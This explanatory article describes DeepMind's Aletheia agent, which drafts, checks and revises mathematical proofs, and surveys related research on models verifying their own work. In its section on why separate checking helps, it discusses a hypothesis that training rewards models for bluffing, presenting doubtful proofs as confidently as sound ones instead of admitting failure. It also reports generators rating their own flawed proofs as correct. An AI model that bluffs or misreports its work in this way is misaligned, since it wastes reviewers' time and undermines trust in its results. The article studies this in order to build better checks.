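# Aletheia: how Google DeepMind's mathematics agent generates, checks and revises proofs

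## What Aletheia is and what it was built on

Aletheia is a mathematics research agent that Google DeepMind announced in February 2026. It takes a problem written in ordinary mathematical prose and tries to produce a proof in the same form. An agent here is a program that calls a language model many times and follows a set procedure for handling each reply. In Aletheia, one part writes a candidate solution, another checks it and a third revises it. This cycle repeats until the checker approves a solution or the number of attempts reaches a preset limit. Aletheia uses Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models.

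The name Aletheia refers to the part of the agent that judges proofs. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, call it a homage to the Greek goddess of Truth. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, emphasize judging because they regard reliability as the main obstacle to wider use of AI in research mathematics, since few people have the time and knowledge to check a proof. They suspect that many mathematicians would accept a system that solves fewer problems if its answers were right more often.

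Tony Feng, a mathematician at Berkeley, led the project with Quoc Le and Thang Luong. The main paper has 28 authors, seven of whom are mathematicians at universities or research institutes. Several of those seven also graded the agent's output or used it in their own research. Most of the evidence about Aletheia therefore comes from people who helped build it.

### What DeepMind released

DeepMind first published a case study on the Erdős problems, open questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, on 29 January 2026. The main paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 February and describes the agent's design, its scores on two benchmarks and its contributions to several research papers. A day later, Luong and Mirrokni (2026) presented the agent to a general audience in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery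 with Gemini Deep Think*, alongside separate work in physics and computer science. They claimed no major advance in mathematics for the agent and graded its strongest results as being of publishable quality.

The report on FirstProof is dated 24 February. FirstProof is a set of ten research questions that a group of academic mathematicians published on 5 February, and they planned to release their own solutions eight days later. In March, DeepMind revised the main paper to include the FirstProof results.

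DeepMind also put raw prompts and outputs in a public repository. For three of the research papers, the main paper summarises the exchange between the mathematicians and the AI in a "Human-AI Interaction Card", a short table of who contributed what and in which order. Some of the AI output in the cards came from Gemini Deep Think, the reasoning mode on which DeepMind built Aletheia, rather than from Aletheia itself. Deep Think proved the opening inequality in one paper and proposed a generalisation in another.

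Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, a product announcement from the same month, mentions specialised agents for research mathematics in passing. Google opened Deep Think itself to paying subscribers, and to selected researchers and companies through an API.

### Gemini Deep Think and computing time

The base model is the trained Gemini model that every part of Aletheia calls. After training, answering each question takes more computation, called inference-time compute, and the developer can choose how much to use. A reasoning model uses much of this compute to produce thinking tokens, the intermediate text that comes before its final answer. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) In that text the model can try a step, drop it and try another. The reader may never see this text.

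When a model follows a single long train of thought, one bad early idea can use up all its thinking time. Deep Think follows several at once. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, from August 2025, describes a model that generates many ideas in parallel and may revise or combine them before it answers. Given a conjectured inequality, for example, the model might attempt an induction while also looking for a counterexample. Google also gives the model more time on each question and trained it to use that time well through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts so that the model produces more like them.

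Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, credits the same parallel reasoning for the scores of the next version, which reached subscribers on 4 December 2025. Neither announcement specifies how many lines of reasoning run in parallel or how they are merged.

Because Deep Think runs its lines of reasoning in parallel, DeepMind can raise or lower the compute per question and measure how the results change. "Deep Think" is therefore the name of a mode whose strength can vary. The version that took part in the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad needed hours for a hard problem. The variant that Google sold to subscribers a few weeks later was faster, but by the company's internal evaluation it would have earned a bronze medal on the same problems instead of a gold.

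DeepMind's description of how Aletheia relates to Deep Think is slightly confusing. Feng and colleagues say they built the agent "on top of" Deep Think, but also that each of its three parts makes its own series of calls to a generic base model, and they use the same base model for both when comparing the two systems. It is easiest to think of them as two ways of using inference-time compute on one trained model. Deep Think uses it for parallel lines of reasoning, while Aletheia uses it through a scaffold, the prompts and control logic that determine what to ask the model, in what order, and when to stop.

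### The 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading annual mathematics contest for pre-university students. It has six problems, each worth seven points. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that an advanced version of Deep Think solved five of the six problems perfectly in July 2025, scoring 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The model worked within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours, and the contest's coordinators graded its answers by the criteria they apply to students. The organisers confirmed that the answers were complete and correct, but did not review the model or the process behind it.

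The form of the proofs had changed as much as the score since the year before. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had earned 28 points, a silver-medal score, by working in formal languages. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step, whereas a natural-language proof consists of prose and formulas that a reader has to judge. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that even formal proofs need some human judgement, because the program cannot tell whether the formal statement captures the intended problem.

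In 2024 experts had to translate the Olympiad problems into formal languages by hand, and the computation took two to three days. In 2025 Deep Think read the official problem text and wrote its proofs in prose. This made the translators unnecessary, but it also meant that no program could certify the result. The same tradeoff applies to Aletheia.

There is some doubt about how much the gold medal proves. DeepMind had prepared this version of Gemini for the Olympiad by training it further on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data, giving it access to a curated collection of good solutions, and adding general hints on Olympiad problems to its instructions. An experimental OpenAI model reached the same 35 points that month, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), although former medallists, not the IMO, graded it.

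The problems also barely distinguished the gold-medal-level systems from one another. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* rated five of them as easy to medium by Olympiad standards and the sixth as extremely hard. Every system at gold-medal level got full marks on the five and nothing on the sixth. Feng and colleagues later reported that a January 2026 version of Deep Think showed the potential to solve the sixth problem with a very large compute budget and small changes to the prompt. By then the problem had been public for six months, and they do not claim that the model had never seen it.

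### Why research is different

An Olympiad problem is self-contained. Its solution usually runs to a few pages and needs only standard high-school theorems, so the difficulty lies in ingenuity. Research mathematics draws on a vast literature of advanced techniques, and a single paper often fills dozens of pages. Even Olympiad medallists usually need years of postgraduate study before they can contribute to research.

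Language models have read far more of that literature than any one person. Feng and colleagues argue that the models still have only a superficial grasp of advanced subjects, probably because so little text exists on each specialised topic, and that they tend to hallucinate, producing false statements in the same confident style as true ones. The explanation from scarce data is plausible, but the main paper does not test it, and at least one anecdote counts against it. Lisa Carbone, a Rutgers mathematician and one of the early users Google cites, works in a field with very little training data. Deep Think found a subtle logical flaw in a technical paper in that field that human reviewers had missed. This example comes from Google's launch announcement, where the company would be unlikely to report failures.

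Epoch AI's evaluation of the public version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think gives better evidence of how the model handles the literature. Google paid for the work, and Epoch kept editorial control. The mathematician Paata Ivanisvili tried the model on eight problems from his own research, and in six of them it cited works that did not exist or did not contain the results it attributed to them. He concluded that a person would have to check every reference by hand. Another mathematician, Dan Romik, asked for references for a number theory lemma and for a survey of a famous open problem, and those appeared to be accurate. Two testers are a small sample, but an Olympiad would not expose this failure because contestants don't need to cite specialist papers.

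Length alone makes a proof more likely to contain an error. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a 20-step proof will be entirely correct about 82 percent of the time, and a 300-step proof about 5 percent of the time. An error rate that hardly matters in a contest can therefore invalidate a research paper. Real errors are not independent and many are repairable, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

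Somebody also has to check the result. The IMO has coordinators who know the answers, but Feng and colleagues note that for a given research problem, there may be only a few people in the world able to judge a solution, and peer review in mathematics typically takes more than a year. A system that produces hundreds of plausible but mostly wrong proofs would use up these experts' limited time. DeepMind therefore built a checker into the agent, let the agent give up on a problem, and gave it Google Search and web browsing so that it could look up its references.

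### The base models behind the results

DeepMind ran Aletheia on several versions of Gemini within a few months, and the results that people quote together often come from different versions. The results from the Erdős run onwards came from three base models.

| Base model | Results that Aletheia produced with it | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | The run on 700 Erdős problems (2–9 December 2025); the contributions to research papers | A Gemini 3 base model, substantially weaker than the January one |
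| January 2026 | The benchmark scores on Olympiad-level and PhD-level problems; one of the two FirstProof runs | The FirstProof report labels this run "Aletheia B" |
| February 2026 | The other FirstProof run | The same base model as the public Gemini 3 Deep Think of that month; the report labels this run "Aletheia A" |

The labels are in reverse chronological order, with Aletheia A using the newer model. In the revised main paper, DeepMind judges the November model to have been substantially weaker, so the Erdős results and the benchmark scores reflect different levels of ability.

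Feng and colleagues write that both FirstProof runs used a better base model and a better scaffold than the December version. If Aletheia did better in February than in December, the improvement could have come from the model, the scaffold, or both. Separating their effects requires a comparison with the same base model.

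## How the generator, verifier and reviser work together

Aletheia's scaffold divides the work among a generator, a verifier and a reviser. Each is a subagent, a part of the agent with one fixed job. Luong and Mirrokni published a flowchart showing how the three connect.

### The three subagents

| Subagent | Receives | Returns | What it can and cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | The problem | A candidate solution | Can choose any approach, including a new one after a failure. Cannot release its own solution. |
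| Verifier | The problem and a candidate | One of three judgements: correct, minor fixes needed, or critically flawed | Can approve a candidate or send it back. Cannot rewrite it. |
| Reviser | A candidate that needs minor fixes | An updated candidate | Can repair the text. Cannot approve its own repair. |

The flowchart shows only boxes and arrows, so some of these inputs are inferred. For example, the verifier must receive the problem as well as the candidate, because a sound proof may prove the wrong statement. Luong and Mirrokni write that the verifier identifies flaws, so its output probably explains what is wrong as well as giving a judgement.

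### The loop

The verifier's judgement determines the next step. If the candidate is correct, the agent returns it. If it needs minor fixes, the reviser updates it and the new version goes back to the verifier. If it is critically flawed, the agent drops it and the generator starts again. If no candidate passes, the preset limit on attempts ends the run. In pseudocode, a run looks roughly like this:

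```
candidate = generate(problem)
repeat up to LIMIT times:
    verdict = verify(problem, candidate)
    if verdict is "correct":
        return candidate
    if verdict is "minor fixes needed":
        candidate = revise(problem, candidate, verdict)
    if verdict is "critically flawed":
        candidate = generate(problem)
return "No solution found"
```

This version counts every reading by the verifier as one attempt. The main paper does not define "attempt", and the limit might apply only to fresh drafts. In that case, a limit of ten would allow ten different drafts, with any number of repairs to each, instead of ten readings in all.

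The FirstProof runs also had a time limit. In their report on those runs, Feng and colleagues count a problem as unanswered if the agent printed "No solution found" or returned nothing in time.

The loop can recover from most of the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier rejects a sound proof, the agent writes another. If the verifier mistakes a hopeless draft for a fixable one, it can still reject the draft after the reviser has worked on it. But if the verifier approves a wrong proof, the run ends and the proof is not checked again.

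The amount of compute a run uses is hard to predict. The verifier reads every version that the generator or the reviser writes, so a successful run with *g* drafts and *r* revisions has *g* + *r* readings. If a draft takes *G* units of compute on average, a revision *R* and a reading *V*, the run takes *gG* + *rR* + (*g* + *r*)*V* units. An easy problem may need one draft and one reading. A hard problem may need more drafts and revisions, and each draft may take more compute. This is why Feng and colleagues could not precisely control how much compute Aletheia used when they compared it with Deep Think.

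Aletheia used about ten times as much compute on the seventh FirstProof problem as on any earlier problem. According to Feng and colleagues, the generator needed far more computation to produce a candidate, and it took more exchanges before the verifier accepted one.

The researchers also ran a variant, Aletheia Af, that overrode the usual control logic and forced the agent to use more compute on generation. They stopped it to save compute soon after it solved two problems, both of which the standard agent also solved. The trial was too short to show whether using more compute on drafts helps. But the need for an override suggests that the scaffold normally adjusts how much compute the generator uses during a run.

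### Calls inside each subagent

Each subagent makes its own series of calls to the base model, so a single line of the pseudocode, such as `generate(problem)`, can stand for many calls. The main paper does not describe these internal steps, so we can only guess at them. The generator might write several proofs in parallel and keep the best one, and the verifier might read a proof several times and compare the results.

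If each subagent made ten calls whenever it ran, a run with one draft, one revision and two checks would take forty calls, although the flowchart would show only four steps. A verifier that pools ten readings may catch errors that a single reading would miss. Some of Aletheia's advantage could therefore come from these inner calls, but the flowchart doesn't show how much they contribute compared with the outer loop.

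The loop can run without web search or other tools. Aletheia had access to these tools for research problems, but DeepMind ran it without them on its Olympiad-level benchmark.

### A worked example

The small example below shows the difference between a fixable proof and a critically flawed one. It is an illustration, not an Aletheia transcript.

Every odd number has the form 4*k* + 1 or 4*k* + 3. Suppose the problem is to prove that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4*k* + 3, such as 3, 7 and 11. The generator writes this draft:

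> Take any finite list of primes p₁, …, pₙ of the form 4k + 3, and let N = 4p₁…pₙ − 1. Then N has a prime factor q of the form 4k + 3. No prime on the list divides N, because each of them divides N + 1. So q is a new prime of the required form, and no finite list is complete.

The second sentence gives no reason why *N* has such a factor. The verifier has to check whether there is one, and here there is a short one. *N* is odd, so all its prime factors are odd. The product of two numbers of the form 4*k* + 1 has the same form, because (4*a* + 1)(4*b* + 1) = 4(4*ab* + *a* + *b*) + 1. If every prime factor of *N* had the form 4*k* + 1, *N* would too. But *N* is one less than a multiple of 4, so it has the form 4*k* + 3, and at least one of its prime factors must as well.

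With the list 3, 7, 11, for instance, *N* is 923, which equals 13 × 71. The factor 13 has the form 4*k* + 1, but 71 is 4 × 17 + 3 and is not on the list. The verifier would mark the proof as needing a minor fix, the reviser would add the missing argument, and the verifier would approve the new version. The run would take one draft, one revision and two checks by the verifier.

Now change the problem to primes of the form 4*k* + 1, such as 5, 13 and 17. The generator adapts the same draft:

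> Take any finite list of primes p₁, …, pₙ of the form 4k + 1, and let N = 4p₁…pₙ + 1. Then N has a prime factor q of the form 4k + 1. No prime on the list divides N, because each of them divides N − 1. So q is a new prime of the required form, and no finite list is complete.

The gap is in the same place, but here the missing claim is false. If the list contains only 5, then *N* = 4·5 + 1 = 21 = 3·7, and both 3 and 7 have the form 4*k* + 3. The product of two such numbers has the form 4*k* + 1, so a number of the form 4*k* + 1 need not have a prime factor of that form. Adding a sentence cannot repair the proof, so the verifier should judge the draft critically flawed.

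A verifier that tried only one or two lists could easily miss the problem. If the list contains only 13, then *N* is 53, a prime of the right form. If the list is 5, 13, then *N* is 261 = 3² × 29, and 29 also has the right form.

The generator then needs a different construction, such as *M* = (2p₁…pₙ)² + 1. Write *x* for 2p₁…pₙ, and let *q* be any prime factor of *M*. Since *M* is odd, *q* is odd. *x*² leaves the same remainder as −1 when divided by *q*, so *x*⁴ leaves 1 and is the smallest positive power of *x* that does. By Fermat's little theorem, *x*^(*q* − 1) also leaves 1, so 4 must divide *q* − 1. Every prime factor of *M* therefore has the form 4*k* + 1. None is on the list, because each listed prime divides *M* − 1. If the list contains only 5, *M* is 101, a prime equal to 4 × 25 + 1. This run would take two drafts, no revisions and two readings.

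The two flawed drafts look almost identical, so the verifier has to try to fill the gap itself to tell them apart. It can't judge by the size of the correction, because replacing 4p₁…pₙ + 1 with (2p₁…pₙ)² + 1 changes only a few symbols but requires a different proof. The theorem is true in both cases, so a verifier that checked only the conclusion would approve the bad draft.

If the verifier wrongly classified the second draft as fixable, the reviser would have to justify a false statement. A language model may well produce a fluent but false argument, and the second reading would be the last chance to catch it.

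### A real revision

The main paper contains one real example of a solution before and after a rewrite, though it comes from Deep Think, not Aletheia. The example is the sixth problem of the 2025 Olympiad, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The answer is 2112.

Deep Think's first solution reached that number and outlined a valid proof. But it took the crucial lower bound from a "known theorem" that probably does not exist in the form cited, and Feng and colleagues thought the solution worth only one to three points out of seven. They then gave the model the problem and its own solution, and asked it to replace the advanced theorems with elementary, self-contained arguments. The second version proved the lower bound from scratch, and they judged it correct. It ran at one-sixteenth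 of the first attempt's compute setting.

In this case, people did the verifier's work by finding the flaw and telling the model what kind of repair to make. Aletheia automates that step, which is harder to automate than the rewriting.

The rewrite also introduced an error in the size of the large tiles in the middle of the grid. The first version correctly gave them as 45 × 45, but the second gives them as 44 × 44, which is too small to fill the space between the uncovered squares. The error is easy to correct and doesn't affect the number of tiles, but it shows why a revised proof needs to be checked again, even when the reviser had only one thing to fix.

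### The filter prompt published with FirstProof

An appendix to the FirstProof report includes a long "verification and extraction prompt", which DeepMind used outside the agent. After Aletheia returned a solution, the researchers put the problem and solution into this prompt and ran it through Gemini 3 Deep Think. The report's interaction card lists the prompt as a separate human step after Aletheia's response. The prompt reads much like instructions for Aletheia's verifier, and its three verdicts match the verifier's three judgements. But its wording follows the standards that the FirstProof organisers set for the challenge, so the internal verifier's prompt may look quite different.

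The prompt tells the model to act as an expert reviewer for a leading journal. The model should first analyse the problem independently to work out the correct method and the cases where an argument might fail. It should then check the solution line by line for logical fallacies, unstated assumptions, calculation errors and lack of rigour. It must reply with a critique, exactly one verdict, and a final part that depends on the verdict.

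| Verdict | When it applies | What the model writes next |
|---|---|---|
| CORRECT | The solution is flawless, fully rigorous and needs no changes | A brief statement of why it meets publication standards |
| FIXABLE | The core approach is sound, but the solution has minor errors, skips steps or lacks rigour | A complete corrected solution, from start to finish |
| WRONG | The solution has a fundamental flaw, or nobody could save it without rewriting the core approach | An explanation of the fatal flaw, with no new solution |

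Asking for independent analysis first gives the model something to compare the solution with. In the example above, a reviewer who had already thought about numbers of the form 4*k* + 1 would probably remember that 21 = 3·7 before reading the draft's false claim. However, the prompt includes both the problem and the solution, so the model can see the solution while doing its own analysis. A stricter scaffold would make two calls and withhold the solution from the first.

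The critique comes before the verdict for a similar reason. Each part of a language model's output depends on the text before it, so the verdict can draw on a critique that is already written. If the verdict came first, the critique might simply justify it. The order probably matters less for a reasoning model, which can reach a verdict in its thinking tokens before it writes either.

Under the rules for the final part, the filter can reject or repair a solution, but it cannot replace a failed approach with a new one, so it does not become a second generator. When it repairs a solution, it must produce a complete proof, not a list of corrections, so the researchers don't have to edit the text themselves. This was important because DeepMind wanted no human intervention in producing the solutions.

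The instructions conflict in one place. The opening requires the model to output a correct solution as a LaTeX document (the standard format for mathematical papers), but the rule for CORRECT requires only a short explanation.

The filter in effect combines a verifier and a reviser in one prompt, but it doesn't send revised proofs back to be verified, as Aletheia does. The interaction card shows only one Deep Think response after the filter prompt, so a proof the filter rewrote apparently went straight to the human experts. In the FirstProof runs, the filter gave each of its three verdicts at least once, and it rejected one solution that Aletheia had returned.

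That rejection shows that a further check can catch an error the agent missed, but not that this prompt is better than the internal one. The rejected solution came from the run with the January base model, while the filter used the newer Gemini 3 Deep Think. The filter could have caught the error because of the newer model, the wording of the prompt, or the additional check itself.

The filter did not always follow its own instructions. Its prompt includes two instructions to check that every citation gives a precise statement number, so that a reader can find the exact theorem. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that many final solutions did not do this. One solution to the second problem cited two papers without any statement numbers and still received the verdict CORRECT, which the prompt defines as needing no changes. Because the filter can miss such a small, easily spotted fault, the prompt's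 strict definition of correctness is weak evidence that the proofs meet it.

### What DeepMind has not disclosed

The basic design is not new. Feng and colleagues mention a similar scaffold by Huang and Yang, which raised GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems, and another system, FullProof, built by George Salafatinos. What distinguishes Aletheia must lie largely in the details, and the two papers and the announcement omit many of them:

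- The internal prompts of the three subagents. The main paper credits "well-chosen prompt scaffolding" with helping the model to notice its errors, but its appendices contain only sample problems, solutions and the Olympiad rewriting prompt. The raw prompts in the FirstProof report are the problem statements that the researchers gave to the agent.
- The limit on attempts, the definition of an attempt, and the length of the time limit for FirstProof.
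- The number of base-model calls that each subagent makes, and how it combines the replies.
- Which subagents can use web search. A verifier that can look up a cited theorem has a much better chance of noticing that it does not exist.
- The absolute cost of a run. The FirstProof report gives costs only as multiples of the cost of one earlier Erdős solution.

Feng and colleagues also do not explain how they improved the scaffold between the Erdős run and the FirstProof runs. The first version of the main paper and the March revision describe the loop in identical words, so the same short description covers at least two different scaffolds.

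It would be especially useful to know what information the subagents pass to each other. The reviser presumably receives the verifier's objections, since otherwise it would have to find the flaw again. It is harder to guess what the generator receives when it starts again. If it receives only the problem, it might produce the faulty 4p₁…pₙ + 1 argument several times in a row. If it also receives the failed draft and the objections, it can avoid that mistake, but it may stay too close to an approach it should abandon.

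The papers also do not establish whether DeepMind trained any subagent for its role. The main paper describes training the Gemini model to reason and use tools, but mentions no separate training for generating, verifying or revising. If the verifier is the ordinary model with a different prompt, other developers could copy much of the design with any strong model. If DeepMind trained it to judge proofs, some of Aletheia's advantage comes from that training rather than the loop.

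## Why a separate check finds errors the generator missed

Aletheia's generator and verifier call the same base model, so the verifier has no more mathematical knowledge than the generator. Feng and colleagues report that the model could identify flaws it had missed while writing a solution, once they separated the final solution from the thinking tokens that led to it and prompted the model carefully. This is why DeepMind separated the verifier from the generator.

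The paper gives no error counts for this observation. It also describes the two changes together, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from removing the thinking tokens and how much from the prompt.

### Two explanations

Feng and colleagues offer two explanations and do not choose between them. One is that training rewards the model for guessing or bluffing. Suppose training gives one point for a correct solution and nothing for anything else. A model whose solution has probability *p* of being correct earns *p* points on average by submitting it and none by reporting that it has no solution, so submitting scores higher however small *p* is. If the grader sometimes misses errors, writing a doubtful step as confidently as a sound one also raises the average score. On this account, the model can spot the flaw, but training did not reward it for pointing the flaw out.

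The other explanation is that a long reasoning trace could make a wrong proof seem sounder to the model than it is. By the time the model writes up a proof, its context may hold thousands of tokens of its own reasoning that lead towards that proof.

Let *x* be the problem, *y* a solution and *t* the trace. Write *C*(*y* | *x*, *t*) for the model's confidence that *y* is correct when it can see the trace, and *C*(*y* | *x*) for its confidence when it sees only the problem and the solution. The trace is misleading if, on average over wrong solutions,

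*C*(*y* | *x*, *t*) > *C*(*y* | *x*).

Extra evidence about a wrong solution should, on average, lower an ideal judge's confidence in it, or at worst leave it unchanged. So if the trace raises the model's confidence in wrong solutions, the model is misreading the evidence.

The flawed proof about primes of the form 4*k* + 1 shows how this could happen. While thinking, the generator might have tried the list 13 and then the list 5, 13. Its false claim about prime factors happens to hold for both, so the claim would look tested. A verifier that sees only the finished proof finds the claim stated without support. It has to look for a reason, and may well try the list containing only 5, which gives the counterexample 21 = 3·7.

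### How to tell them apart

The explanations predict different results when only one of the two changes is made. To test them, researchers could show or hide the trace and, separately, ask the model either to submit the solution as its own or to review it for errors.

| What the model sees | What it has to do | If training rewards bluffing | If the trace misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace and solution | Submit | Misses the flaw | Misses the flaw |
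| Trace and solution | Review | Finds the flaw | Misses the flaw |
| Solution only | Submit | Misses the flaw | Finds the flaw |
| Solution only | Review | Finds the flaw | Finds the flaw |

DeepMind's observation compares the top and bottom rows, where both explanations predict the same result. Testing the middle rows would distinguish between them. Real results would be differences in rates, and both explanations could be partly right.

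Such an experiment would need to give the model equal compute in every condition, because a second reading gives it another chance to find an error. It would also need a version that replaces the trace with irrelevant text of the same length, to control for context length. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and had models write them again in different contexts. With a long inserted text in the context, the models ended their reasoning in 46 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent without it, and used fewer words such as "wait" that tend to introduce a check. Hiding a trace may therefore help partly because it shortens the context, whatever the trace contains.

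### Models checking their own work

Earlier research gave little reason to expect a model to correct itself. The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concluded that self-correction works where reliable external feedback is available. Running code provides such feedback, but nothing comparable exists for a natural-language proof.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models leave errors uncorrected because they lack the ability to correct them or because they don't use it. It places the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply and keeps everything else the same. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in the correction rate when the error is in the model's own reply. For example, a model that corrects 80 percent of errors in the user's message but only 28 percent in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65 percent.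 The average across 14 open-source models was 64.5 percent.

The text was the same in both conditions, so a misleading trace can't explain this gap. Tsui attributes it to training data rather than bluffing. The datasets usually used to train non-reasoning models contain almost no examples of a writer correcting a mistake midway, while those for reasoning models contain many. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent.

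However, most of those errors were planted, and the 14 models were not reasoning models. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and attributed them to the user, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. Aletheia's verifier has to find natural errors like these, and changing only the attributed author does little to help models catch them.

There is also evidence that a model is less likely to change an earlier answer when it can see it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities. They then let it answer again, sometimes with advice from a fictitious second model. It changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when they hid its first answer, and 13.1 percent when they showed it. When it saw its first answer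 and received no advice, it never changed its answer.

This is close to the comparison of *C*(*y* | *x*, *t*) with *C*(*y* | *x*), but Kumaran and colleagues hid the answer rather than the trace. Aletheia's verifier has to see the solution, so some of this pull may remain even when the trace is hidden. They also found that models give too much weight to advice that contradicts them. If this also holds for proofs, a reviser might abandon a sound step because the verifier objected to it.

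Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this separation on code, technical documents and presentation scripts rather than proofs. He planted 150 errors in 30 of these and had Claude Opus 4.6 review each one, either in the session that produced it or in a new session containing only the finished piece. He scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were justified. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6 percent, while second reviews in the original session scored 21.7 percent. Single reviews in the original session scored 27.1 percent, which was not significantly different from the new-session score. Song had first reported a clear advantage over single reviews, but withdrew that claim after excluding a run whose records he couldn't verify. His results support using a new session for a second review, but don't show that a new session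 is better for a first review.

Some checks inside a trace are useful too. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) distinguishes checks of a whole solution from checks of a step the model has just written. Whole-solution checks mostly end by restating the original answer, whether or not it is right. Models made about three times as many step-by-step checks, and these did correct errors. A model seems less likely to revise its work once it has a complete answer, which is when Aletheia hands the solution to its verifier.

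### Huang and Yang's pipeline

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a scaffold like Aletheia's, built from prompts alone. A model writes a solution and then tries to improve it. Under a separate verifier prompt, the same model checks every step without repairing anything and sorts the problems it finds into critical errors and gaps in justification. The model can remove mistaken items from this list before it revises the solution. The scaffold accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times.

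The pipeline solved five of the six Olympiad problems with each of its three base models, which is gold-medal level. Huang and Yang compare this with scores from MathArena, an independent evaluation project that had each model write 32 solutions per problem and pick its best. Those scores were 31.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21.4 percent for Grok 4 and 38.1 percent for GPT-5. MathArena also ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 university contest, where it scored 94.5 percent, compared with 57.7 percent for the model alone.

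The verifier may not account for all of this large improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per call, and it nearly always used them all on its first attempt at an Olympiad problem. The self-improvement step gave it up to 32,768 more before any verification, and Huang and Yang saw the solutions improve noticeably at that stage. They did not run an ablation without the verifier. They base their view that it seldom misses critical errors on experience, not a measured error rate.

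### DeepSeekMath-V2's trained verifier

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its verifier instead of relying on prompts. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scored 0. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the verifier for matching the mathematicians' scores. The three scoring levels correspond closely to the three judgements of Aletheia's verifier.

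A verifier could still give a bad proof the right score while inventing errors to justify it. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, which judges whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the score. When they added its judgements to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also produced those quality ratings, so they are not an independent measure.

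Shao and colleagues made an observation similar to DeepMind's. When they had the generator write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore changed the reward so that the proof's score counted for 0.76 of the total and the accuracy of the self-assessment for 0.24.

Suppose a proof is either right, with probability *p*, or wrong, and the written assessment is otherwise faultless. A generator that declares success has an expected reward of *p*. One that admits failure has an expected reward of 0.76*p* + 0.24(1 − *p*), which is higher whenever *p* is below one half. Under the simpler reward described earlier, admitting failure never gave a higher expected reward.

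After this training, the generator could use its own scores to pick out its better proofs. This favours the bluffing explanation, because the model learned to assess itself honestly in the same response as the proof, with its reasoning still visible. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) similarly reports that small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after training in verification. Neither result rules out the other explanation, because training might also teach a model to resist a misleading trace.

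At contest level, a model can usefully check its own proofs. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues used the final generator both to write proofs and to check them. It started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, then revised the best until one passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Human experts judged that it had solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems, and gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest on which the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

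### OSVerify: proposing and validating errors

OSVerify, a system from Stanford, gives the tasks of finding and confirming errors to different agents. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposer that reads the whole proof, then its halves, then smaller pieces, and lists anything that might be wrong. A validator receives the full proof with one suspected error at a time and decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or substantial. OSVerify rejects the proof if the validator confirms even one substantial error.

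The same model was much better at judging one named error than a whole solution. Nie and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a judge ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance. On solutions to FirstProof problems, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged individual errors.

They then compared OSVerify with voting, in which the model judges the whole solution 16 times and the system counts the votes for rejection. The table gives the percentage of wrong solutions that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5 percent of the valid ones.

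| Test set | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam problems | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| Hard2Verify, a set of AI-written solutions | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| FirstProof problems | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |

These figures somewhat overstate performance, because Nie and colleagues chose the rejection threshold using the same solutions they tested on. The sets are also small. Only 35 solutions to FirstProof problems were valid, so a 5 percent limit on false rejections allowed just one. With no false rejections allowed, the untrained version rejected no wrong Putnam solutions. Still, OSVerify also beat voting when both used the same number of tokens, so extra compute doesn't explain its advantage.

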